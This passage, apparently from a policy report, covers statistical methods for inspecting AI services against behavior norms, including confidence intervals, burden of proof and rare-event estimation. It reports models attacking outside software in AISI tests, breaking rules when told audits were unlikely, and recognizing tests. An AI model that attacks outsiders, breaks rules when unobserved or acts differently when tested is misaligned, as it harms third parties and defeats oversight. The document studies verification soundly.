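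*BMMS* also applies the same idea to laws and industry rules. Rhodes and Singer, of the company Confidential Core AI, extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents. A panel of three models kept the 489 that an AI could meet or break in a single reply or action. The panel kept 68% of the obligations in developers' specifications but only 25% of those in financial conduct rules, which mostly bind firms. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Inspectors can't test a design duty just by grading replies, so a norm that will be tested by sampling has to limit the outputs themselves.

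For each obligation they tested, Rhodes and Singer used four prompts: a direct request, a scenario, a borderline case and one that pressured the model to break the rule. GPT-4o violated the strict rules in OpenAI's specification on 58 of 160 prompts, or 36.2%. It violated 70.7% of those rules at least once. Neither figure shows how often the model breaks the rules in ordinary use, since a quarter of the prompts applied pressure. The version of GPT-4o they tested was also sixteen months older than the specification.

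Rhodes and Singer then had two other models regrade some of the stored replies. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model violated the strict rules of its own developer:

| Model tested | Claude Opus 4.5 as grader | Gemini 3.7 Flash as grader | GPT-5.4 as grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 7.4% |

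The samples are small, with 40 prompts for GPT-4o and 27 for each Claude model. Even so, one grader found nearly twice as many violations by GPT-4o as another did in the same replies. The graders also agreed less often about weaker models, so inspectors shouldn't calibrate a grader on one provider's replies and reuse the result for another's. The overall ranking of the models hardly changed with the grader, so the choice of grader matters less when a threshold compares a service with a reference system than when it is a fixed limit. Parties who want a fixed limit should agree on the grader before the test.

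Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for content that the providers' usage policies prohibit. Inspectors checking compliance with a norm on dangerous content would need the right to make such requests.

### The tested system and the supplied system

The answers users receive depend on the model, the temperature, the filters, the available tools and the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model). *SpecEval* and *BMMS* both used settings that make the model pick its top-scoring token, but many services use other settings.

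The system prompt alone can greatly change the result. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve models as purchasing assistants and told them about a regulation requiring certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt stated the regulation as a plain requirement, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it did so in 34% of trials. An inspector who tests a model without the deployer's instructions may therefore get results that don't apply to the product customers use.

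AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows the same problem with filters. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested how often models would attack outsiders by slipping malicious code into public software (a supply-chain attack). They gave the models a hard simulated cybersecurity exercise, with instructions that listed the networks the model was allowed to attack. The internet appeared to be available by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed.

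A model wrote 100 scenarios, following guidance on what was likely to bring out this behavior. The researchers set aside the ten scenarios that had brought it out most often in early testing and ran the other 90 five times each. Model graders assessed the runs, and people checked the grading. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security. GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never completed one. Even if the correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.5, the 450 runs would provide as much information as 150 independent runs, which is easily enough to tell 29% from 6%.

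But the researchers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters designed to block this kind of activity, and they think the classifiers would probably have stopped much of it. The 29.2% was therefore measured without the filters, in scenarios chosen to elicit attacks, and can't prove that the supplied service breaks a norm. If the filters stopped 99% of the attacks, about 0.3% of such runs would still contain one, and if they stopped 99.9%, about 0.03% would. Inspectors have to test the model and its filters together rather than assume one of these rates, because the attacks that a model disguises best may be the ones that a filter misses.

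Testing without filters is also useful, both to measure a model's underlying capability, which OpenAI says is why AISI disabled the classifiers in its July exercise, and to show what would happen if the filters failed. But a norm has to specify which configuration its limit applies to, because testers and providers already dispute this in public. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, again without the public version's guardrails (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*).

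A provider could also give inspectors a safer system than its customers get. Ahmed and colleagues cite audits showing that providers may serve compressed versions of a model without saying so. The simplest protection is for inspectors to send part of the sample through ordinary accounts opened under other names, then compare the violation rates from the two kinds of account.

### Models that recognize a test

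Even the right configuration may behave differently in a test, because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment with an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, identified a human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

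GPT-6 Astra likewise noticed a real bug in one of the simulated CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. At other times, it claimed to have found errors that reviewers could not confirm, or wrote that it should treat the effects of its actions as real. Souly and colleagues call this *simulation awareness* and consider it the main potential limitation of their results. They think it may have led to some of the attacks. In other tests, it could make a model more careful than usual. Since inspectors don't know the direction or size of the effect, they can't correct for it as they can for grader error.

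Evaluators can make the test more realistic. In Souly and colleagues' test, the model running the simulation had tools for details it tended to get wrong and could go back and repair mistakes. Okamoto and colleagues placed their purchasing assistant in an ordinary workplace chat. Neither step guarantees that a model won't notice it is being tested.

Sampling real traffic avoids the problem, because the users' requests are genuine. Inspectors draw finished conversations at random from the provider's records and grade them. The sample reflects the real filters, system prompts and mix of requests. To protect privacy, they could do the grading on the provider's premises, with names removed. The provider might delete violations before the sample is drawn, but inspectors can send their own requests through ordinary accounts and check that those conversations appear in the records. They also have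 to separate ordinary requests from jailbreaks.

Inspectors can test how a new model behaves before its release, which they can't learn from traffic records, by giving it a large set of everyday tasks. If the model is an agent, they again have to simulate the websites and programs it uses. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks before it released GPT-6 Astra. The simulation produced 34 flags for serious misconduct by Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI concluded that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

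In AISI's scenarios, Astra had attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. The two results are compatible because the tests measured different behavior in different tasks. OpenAI's everyday tasks are the closer match for a limit on violations in ordinary use, although the company was testing its own product and a flag is not yet a confirmed violation.

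## Confidence intervals and the rule for reaching a verdict

Suppose inspectors grade 3,000 replies from a service and find 8 violations. The rate in the sample is 0.27%, nearly three times the example norm's limit of 0.1%. But a service whose true rate is exactly 0.1% averages 3 violations in 3,000 replies, and a sample from it will occasionally contain 8 or more by chance. To reach a verdict, the inspectors need to know which true rates could plausibly have produced their result, and what to conclude if those rates include the limit.

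The calculations below assume the replies are independent and correctly graded. If they are not, inspectors have to use the effective sample size and correct for grader error. For example, if the 3,000 replies carried only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, 8 violations would no longer be enough to conclude that the service is above the limit.

### The simple interval

A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from a sample by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of samples, usually 95%. If a hundred teams each drew their own sample from the same service, about 95 of their intervals would contain the true rate, but nobody could tell which ones. The 95% describes the method. People often read it as the chance that the true rate lies in their particular interval, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this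 is a different claim, which requires a different kind of calculation.

The simplest interval starts by scoring each reply 1 if it is a violation and 0 if it isn't. If the true violation rate is $p$, a single score has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent scores has a variance $n$ times smaller, and the square root of that is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the sample rate and the true rate:

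$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title above) states that averages of many independent values roughly follow a bell curve, the normal distribution. On that curve, 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The inspectors don't know $p$, so they use the sample rate $\hat p$ in its place:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

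China's 90% rule allows at most 100 violations in 1,000 answers. At that limit, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points and the confidence interval for the violation rate runs from 8.1% to 11.9%.

AI developers have been slow to adopt even the simple interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) described how the industry mostly printed the highest test score in bold without checking whether the lead could be luck, and recommended reporting standard errors and the simple interval. Miller's worked examples have scores between 63% and 92%, where the bell curve fits well if there are enough questions.

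### Why the simple interval fails near zero

Tolerable violation rates are close to zero, where the simple interval is unreliable. The interval uses a standard error estimated from the sample, so a sample that happens to contain few violations produces a narrow interval. For 3 violations in 1,000 replies, the interval runs from −0.04% to 0.64%, although a rate cannot be negative. With no violations, it shrinks to a single point at zero, which wrongly implies that the inspectors have proved the service never violates the norm.

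For a service with a true rate of exactly 0.1%, the share of supposedly 95% intervals that contain the true rate is:

| Replies in the sample | Intervals that contain the true rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 80% |
| 20,000 | 95% |

Bowyer and colleagues tested the simple 95% interval by simulation. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 100% and simulated 200 tests of each rate at each of four sample sizes. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. They consider the simple interval adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. However, if the true violation rate is 0.1%, even 3,000 replies are too few, because the interval's accuracy depends on how many violations the inspectors can expect to see, which in this case is only three.

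A somewhat larger sample can even make the interval less likely to contain the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 0.5%, the share of intervals that contain it rises with the sample size to 94.5% at 591 observations, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the interval for a sample with exactly one violation reaches just past 0.5% with 591 observations but stops just short of it with 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one violation.

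Textbooks usually advise using the simple interval only when the expected number of violations is at least 5, or at least 10. If the violation rate is at the example norm's limit, that requires at least 5,000 or 10,000 replies. Brown and colleagues showed that these rules are unsafe even for very large samples. With 5 expected violations, the interval's real coverage can be 87.5% or lower, and with 10 it can be 92.6% or lower.

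### The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but doesn't take the standard error from the sample. It contains every true rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the sample rate:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

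$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This interval never extends below zero, and it keeps some width even when the sample contains no violations.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, from 1934, doesn't use the bell curve at all. With $k$ violations in $n$ replies, its lower end is the true rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing $k$ or more violations. Its upper end is the rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing $k$ or fewer:

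$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.025$$

The calculation sums exact probabilities, so the interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is. However, the interval is usually wider than 95% coverage requires.

The table applies all three methods to two results:

| Violations | Sample rate | Simple interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
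| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 in 3,000 | 0.267% | 0.082% to 0.451% | 0.135% to 0.525% | 0.115% to 0.525% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 0.300% | −0.039% to 0.639% | 0.102% to 0.878% | 0.062% to 0.874% |

With 8 violations in 3,000 replies, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals both lie entirely above 0.1%, so either method would support a finding that the service exceeds the limit. With 3 violations in 1,000 replies, the Wilson interval starts just above the limit and the Clopper–Pearson interval starts well below it, so only the Wilson method would support that finding. An agreement that requires "95% confidence" without naming the method doesn't settle which result counts, and each side would favor whichever method suited it after seeing the results.

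Statisticians mostly recommend the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson too conservative, and Brown and colleagues also favor Wilson for small samples. But they judge a method mainly by how often the whole interval contains the true rate, while a finding that a service exceeds the limit depends only on the interval's lower end. Brown and colleagues also warn that Wilson's coverage drops sharply at some true rates very close to zero, and that one-sided intervals have larger errors of a different kind.

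The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson methods disagree about 3 violations in 1,000 replies. A service exactly at the limit has an 8.0% chance of producing at least that many, so using Wilson would convict it more than three times as often as the intended 2.5%. Clopper–Pearson requires a fourth violation, which lowers the chance to 1.9%. It seems the better choice for accusations between states because it guarantees a maximum error rate. The choice matters less with larger samples. At 3,000 replies the methods disagree only about a count of 7, and at 20,000 only about a count of 29.

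The agreement also needs to state the confidence level. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so a service exactly at the limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrongly found in breach. Drafters who accept a 5% chance of that error should specify a 90% interval.

A Bayesian calculation is another option. It starts from a *prior*, which describes how plausible each possible true rate was before the test, and updates it with the sample. The resulting interval does have a 95% chance of containing the true rate, provided that the prior is right. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this method for small samples, with a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. For 3 violations in 1,000 replies, this method gives a 98% probability that the service's true rate exceeds the limit.

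That prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary acceptable reply to the sample. A provider could object that its record justifies a prior equivalent to one violation in 2,000 replies, which would lower the probability to about 65%. A neutral prior is a sensible convention in research, but states in a dispute would fight over the choice, so they would have to fix the prior in advance along with the rest of the method.

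### Three rules for turning an interval into a verdict

An interval that contains the limit is compatible with both compliance and a breach. Three rules are available for such cases:

- *The sample rate decides.* The service fails if its sample rate is above the limit, and nobody calculates an interval.
- *The accuser must prove excess.* The service fails only if the whole interval lies above the limit.
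- *The provider must prove compliance.* The service passes only if the whole interval lies below the limit.

With 20,000 replies and the Clopper–Pearson interval, the rules give these results for the example norm:

| Violations in 20,000 | Sample rate decides | Accuser must prove excess | Provider must prove compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 11 | pass | pass | pass |
| 12 to 20 | pass | pass | fail |
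| 21 to 29 | fail | pass | fail |
| 30 or more | fail | fail | fail |

All three rules agree when the count is very low or very high. A provider with 25 violations passes if the accuser bears the doubt, even though its sample rate is 25% above the limit. A provider with 15 violations fails if it has to prove compliance, even though its sample rate is 25% below the limit. Letting the sample rate decide looks neutral, but it only ignores the doubt. (A "fail" here means only that the service has exceeded the limit, not yet that its provider is in breach.)

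The choice of rule matters even more when the sample is small. With 3,000 replies, no provider could prove compliance with the 0.1% limit, because the upper end of the interval would be 0.12% even if the sample contained no violations.

Levy and Perl's certification test requires the provider to prove compliance. So does the method that Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose for commercial AI products. They turn the interval into an index. For a limit $L$, a sample rate $\hat p$ and an interval with upper end $U$, it is

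$$C = \frac{L - \hat p}{U - \hat p}$$

The numerator of the index is the distance from the sample rate to the limit, and the denominator is the distance from the sample rate to the upper end of the confidence interval. An index above 1 means the whole interval lies below the limit. Albertini and colleagues label an index under 1 "unacceptable" and one over 2 "excellent". In the example with 20,000 replies, 11 violations give an index of 1.04 and 12 give 0.89.

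Unlike a bare verdict, the index shows by how much a service passes. But the label "unacceptable" covers both a service with 12 violations, where the sample leaves some doubt about whether it exceeds the limit, and a service with 40, which almost certainly does. This may not matter to a company deciding whether to launch its own product, since it can wait, but it matters a great deal to an accused state, for which "not proven" is very different from "guilty".

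### False alarms and missed breaches

A verdict based on a sample can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a finding of breach against a party that complied, and a *missed breach* is a failure to detect a breach that occurred. For a given sample size, changing the rule to make one error rarer makes the other more common.

Both errors are easiest to see on a plot of the probability of passing against the true rate, called an operating characteristic curve. An ideal test would pass every service up to the limit and fail every service beyond it, so its curve would drop vertically at the limit, whereas a real test's curve slopes.

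China's 90% rule shows how gentle the slope can be. The Standardization Administration of China allows only two results, compliant and non-compliant. With 1,000 independent answers, the chances of passing are:

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| 87% | 0.2% |
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The rule passes a service at 89%, which should fail, about one time in six, and fails a service at 91%, which should pass, about 12% of the time. It nearly always judges services correctly when they are more than two points from the 90% threshold, so it works well except in close cases. With 10,000 answers, both error rates would fall below 0.1%. A service exactly at 90% would still have a roughly even chance of passing, because a larger sample makes the probability of passing rise more steeply around the threshold but doesn't move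 the point where that probability is about half.

Because a service has to pass both the manual and the technical check, some of the uncertainty counts against the provider. If the two samples were independent and both kinds of grading were accurate, a service at 91% would fail at least one check about 23% of the time, while a service at 89% would pass both 3% of the time.

The three rules for the example norm produce three different curves. With 20,000 replies, the chances of passing are:

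| True violation rate | Sample rate decides | Accuser must prove excess | Provider must prove compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 70% |
| 0.10% | 56% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.15% | 4% | 48% | under 0.1% |
| 0.20% | under 0.1% | 4% | under 0.1% |

The written limit is 0.1% in both cases, but the rate a provider has to aim for depends on who has the burden of proof. If the accuser must prove excess, a service with one and a half times the permitted rate still passes about half the time, and the accuser has a 95% chance of success only when the true rate reaches about 0.2%. If the provider must prove compliance, a service with half the permitted rate fails 30% of tests, and the provider must bring its true rate down to about 0.035% to have a 95% chance of passing.

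### A third verdict

Inspectors can find that the service complies if the whole confidence interval lies below the limit, or that it exceeds the limit if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise, the result is undetermined and they must test further. In a test of 20,000 replies, 12 to 29 violations would give an undetermined result.

This reduces both errors, but many tests are inconclusive. A service exactly at the limit has about a 2% chance of passing, a 2% chance of failing, and a 96% chance of further testing. A service with a true rate of 0.15% has a 52% chance of failing and a 48% chance of further testing, and inspectors will almost never clear it by mistake. Even a good service with a true rate of 0.05% would face a second test 30% of the time.

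How much further testing it takes depends on how far the service is from the limit. To have about an 80% chance of proving that a service exceeds 0.1%, inspectors need samples of roughly these sizes:

| True violation rate | Replies needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.20% | 12,000 |
| 0.15% | 40,000 |
| 0.11% | 800,000 |

Halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of graded replies needed. Miller recommends doing this calculation, called a power analysis, before a test to check whether the planned sample can answer the question. It also helps the drafters of a behavior norm decide which excesses are worth detecting. A state that wants to catch a rate of 0.11% has to pay for 800,000 graded replies, and it may conclude that detecting an excess of a tenth of the limit is not worth the money.

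A service very close to the limit might never produce a firm verdict, so the agreement has to limit the testing and set out what happens when the money or time runs out. At that point the doubt still has to be resolved against one side. But the undetermined verdict will by then have removed most of the cases in which the doubt came from a small sample, and the remaining services will mostly be so close to the limit that a mistake in either direction does little harm. While testing continues, an undetermined result could trigger consultations, as a slight overshoot did under the nuclear understanding of 1974.

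### The EU's table for wastewater

EU law already has a rule of this kind for sewage plants. The directive on urban wastewater limits the pollution in the treated water they release. EU lawmakers recast it in 2024. The new version took effect on 1 January 2025, and member states have until 31 July 2027 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3019* (2024).

The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires samples at regular intervals through the year, each normally collected over 24 hours. One limit is that microbes may use up at most 25 milligrams of oxygen per liter as they break down the pollution. (A plant can instead show that it removed a set percentage of the pollution.) A table in the annex gives the number of samples that may fail, depending on how many the operator takes.

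The table below combines those numbers with the minimum sampling frequency for each size of plant. Plant size is in population equivalents, a unit of sewage roughly equal to what one person produces. The last two columns are calculations that assume independent samples:

| Size of plant | Samples a year | Samples that may fail | Chance of passing if 5% of days fail | Chance of passing if 10% of days fail |
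| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 12 | 2 | 98% | 89% |
| 10,000 to 49,999 | 24 | 3 | 97% | 79% |
| 50,000 to 149,999 | 52 | 5 | 96% | 58% |
| 150,000 or more | 104 | 9 | 96% | 40% |
| Any plant with daily samples | 365 | 25 | 95% | 2% |

The permitted share of failed samples falls from 17% with 12 samples to 7% with 365. These numbers fit the principle that a plant that exceeds the limit on 5% of days should have at most a 5% chance of failing the test. With 7 samples, such a plant has a 4.4% chance of two or more failed samples, so the table permits one. With 8 samples the chance would be 5.7%, so the table permits two. The other increases that are easy to check, at 17, 29 and 54 samples, also fit the principle.

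Under the rule in the table, a plant therefore passes when the evidence is uncertain, so some plants that exceed the limit too often also pass, as the last column shows. A small plant that exceeds the limit on twice as many days as the principle tolerates still passes 89% of the time with monthly samples, but would pass only 2% of the time with daily samples. The required minimum number of samples is important because an operator with a poor plant benefits from taking as few as possible.

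Under normal operating conditions, the directive also allows a failing sample to exceed the concentration limit by at most 100%, or 150% for suspended solids. For nitrogen and phosphorus, the annual mean of the samples must meet the limit, with no allowance for chance.

A norm for AI could include a similar table, and inspectors could apply it without knowing statistics. On the same 5% principle, the example norm would permit 3 violations in 1,000 replies, 6 in 3,000, 15 in 10,000 and 28 in 20,000. The negotiators would have to agree on the principle and the calculation only once, which would settle in advance whether to use the Wilson or the Clopper–Pearson interval.

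### Who should bear the doubt

The case for requiring the accuser to prove that a service exceeds the limit is strongest in agreements between states. A finding of breach can lead to sanctions or end the agreement, and a rival may want one for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Inspectors may also test many services. Suppose that 100 services all have a true rate of 0.09%, just inside the limit, and that inspectors sample 20,000 replies from each. If a service fails whenever its sample rate is above the limit, about 27 fail. If the accuser must prove that the true rate is above the limit, probably one or none does. If each provider must prove that its true rate is within the limit, about 95 fail, and states would not stay long in an agreement that failed most compliant services.

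However, the provider has nearly all the means of removing the doubt. It holds the records, can run its own model at cost and can sample as many replies as it likes, while a foreign accuser may have only a few hundred accounts. If the accuser has to prove excess, the provider benefits from any obstacle to testing, because a small sample rarely proves anything, whereas having to prove compliance gives the provider a reason to let inspectors in. With 200,000 replies instead of 20,000, the provider can have a violation rate of about 0.076%, rather than 0.035%, and still have a 95% chance of proving compliance, so it needs a much smaller safety margin.

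The harm from each error matters too, as it did for Thompson and colleagues in the case of ozone. For insults or careless advice, clearing a service at 0.12% does little harm, and a false accusation may do more. For help with dangerous weapons, a missed breach is far worse. But a provider might be unable to prove a very low rate with any sample it can afford, and a rule that no provider can satisfy amounts to a ban on the service.

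A regulator and a treaty body can assign the burden of proof differently. A regulator that licenses a service before its release can reasonably make the provider prove compliance, because the provider asked for the license and failure means only more work and a delay. The same regulator should have to prove that the service exceeded the limit before it imposes a fine. Between states, the most workable rule is probably that the accuser must prove excess and the accused must allow further testing whenever the result is undetermined. If the accused refuses, the doubt should count against it. Otherwise a state could protect a service that exceeds the limit indefinitely by keeping every sample small.

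Some states will object that further testing could expose trade secrets or private conversations, and that a rival could use repeated complaints to obtain both. This is a reasonable concern about how inspectors get their samples. Testing through ordinary accounts, or grading on the provider's premises, would address much of it without changing who has to prove what.

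## Very rare violations and repeated inspections

States might set the limit for help with dangerous weapons at 1 in a million replies or lower. Inspectors who test a service that meets this limit will usually find no violations, so they need to know what they can conclude from finding none. They will also want to test the service repeatedly, because providers keep changing their models, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

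### The rule of three

If a service's true violation rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent replies contain no violation is $(1-p)^n$. A clean sample rules out, with 95% confidence, every rate at which that chance would be below 5%. The highest remaining rate solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

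$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean replies, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. (With the two-sided 95% intervals used earlier, the 3 becomes 3.7, which is why 3,000 clean replies were not quite enough there.)

A service has to be far better than the limit to be likely to produce a clean sample:

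| True violation rate | Chance that 3 million replies contain no violation |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 million | 5% |
| 1 in 3 million | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 74% |
| 1 in 58 million | 95% |

A larger sample is fairer because inspectors can allow a few violations. With 17 million replies, they could accept up to 10 violations at the same confidence, and a service with a violation rate of 1 in 3 million would pass 97% of the time.

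Generating 3 million replies of 300 tokens each would cost only about $11,000 at $12 per million tokens. Grading them is harder, since people spending a minute on each reply would need 50,000 hours. A model grader with a specificity of 99% would wrongly flag about 30,000 replies, which people could check in 500 hours. But if the grader catches only half of the violations, inspectors need 6 million replies to support the same claim.

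### Sampling the suspect cases

Inspectors can learn more from each reply by focusing on requests that are likely to produce violations. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 concerns the forbidden subject. If 3,000 replies to such requests are clean, the violation rate for these requests is below 0.1%, so they add at most 1 violation per 10 million replies overall. This works only if other requests hardly ever lead to violations, and showing that their violation rate is below 1 in a million would again take 3 million replies. An accuser could also object that the inspectors defined the subject too narrowly, for example by leaving out requests for fiction.

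Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same idea to the replies to a single request. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, in a direction associated with harmful replies. They then sample $k$ replies from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

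$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

$P$ is the reply's probability under the original model, $Q$ is its probability under the unsafe version, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. This method is called importance sampling. Suppose that 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and that each was 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then (100 × 1/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the inspectors would have had a 5% chance of seeing a harmful reply.

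On five small open models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. However, the comparison used 10,000 ordinary replies per request, too few to check estimates far below 1 in 10,000. The method can also give wrong estimates if the unsafe version rarely writes the kind of harmful reply the original would write. Most estimates will then be too low, and a few will be far too high because one reply carries a very large weight.

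Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of the rate over the reference use.

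Building the unsafe version requires the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so a foreign accuser would need the provider's help. A provider could also argue that a result depends on how the inspectors built the unsafe version. To check this, the inspectors could build a second one by a different method and see whether the two estimates agree.

### Using the model's own probabilities

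An inspector with access to the model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of a particular reply without drawing any samples, even if that probability is 1 in a trillion. But the result covers only that exact wording, and the same forbidden instructions could be worded in many other ways. The true chance of a violation is higher by an unknown factor, so an accuser can cite the result as a minimum, but it is little help to a provider as a defense.

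In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton estimate how often a particular token gets the model's top score on random inputs. Importance sampling can fail because its estimate is zero if it finds no inputs that trigger the token. Their alternative is to record the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to them, and calculate how often activations drawn from that distribution would trigger the token.

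*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also works with activations but splits the rare event into stages. A chance of 1 in a million, for example, is the product of six successive chances of 1 in 10. At each stage, the program keeps the activations closest to triggering the token, copies and varies them, and raises the threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that pass each stage.

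Parulekar and Liu tested rates from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton's method tended to overestimate them, while the new method was less biased. The new method usually performed better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the older one could perform better when underestimates counted much more. In a dispute, an accuser would want the method that tends to overestimate and a provider would want the other, so the parties would have to agree on one beforehand. They are unlikely to face that choice soon, because the experiments covered only single tokens in models with one, two or four layers.

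### Extrapolating from the worst requests

Even when every reply in a small test is acceptable, some requests are more likely than others to produce a violation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast what will happen with many more requests. They measure each request's *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many replies. They convert $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line to these points and extend it to much smaller shares.

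The justification comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns. A straight line corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel distribution. The line implies that the logarithm of the worst request's elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the worst of 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the worst of 100,000. A test that draws one reply to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly find no violations, even though the worst of 100,000 requests is forecast to produce one in a tenth of its replies.

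Extending the line magnifies small measurement errors. If the probability for the worst of 1,000 requests were $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for 100,000 requests would fall from 10% to about 1%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all their settings, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments used the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request's probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

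Their largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test requests to the example service's 100 million a day requires a hundred-thousandfold extrapolation. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of requests as the test contains. They give no uncertainty range, and without one nobody can apply the rules on who bears the doubt. A provider could also object that ten data points determined the forecast. Such a forecast is a good reason to test more requests like the worst ten, but it is too uncertain to support a finding of breach.

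### The certification proposal of April 2026

Levy and Perl's certification procedure also estimates failures that are too rare to count. Once the authority has fixed the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, the auditor uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. They were designed for classifiers, systems that assign an input to a category, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian":

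1. RoMA takes one input and makes many slightly altered versions, for example by adding glare to a photograph.
2. For each version, it records how confident the system is in the most likely wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution and, if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do.
4. It uses the normal curve to calculate how often the wrong answer's score would cross the failure threshold.
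5. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, to get the upper bound on the failure rate.

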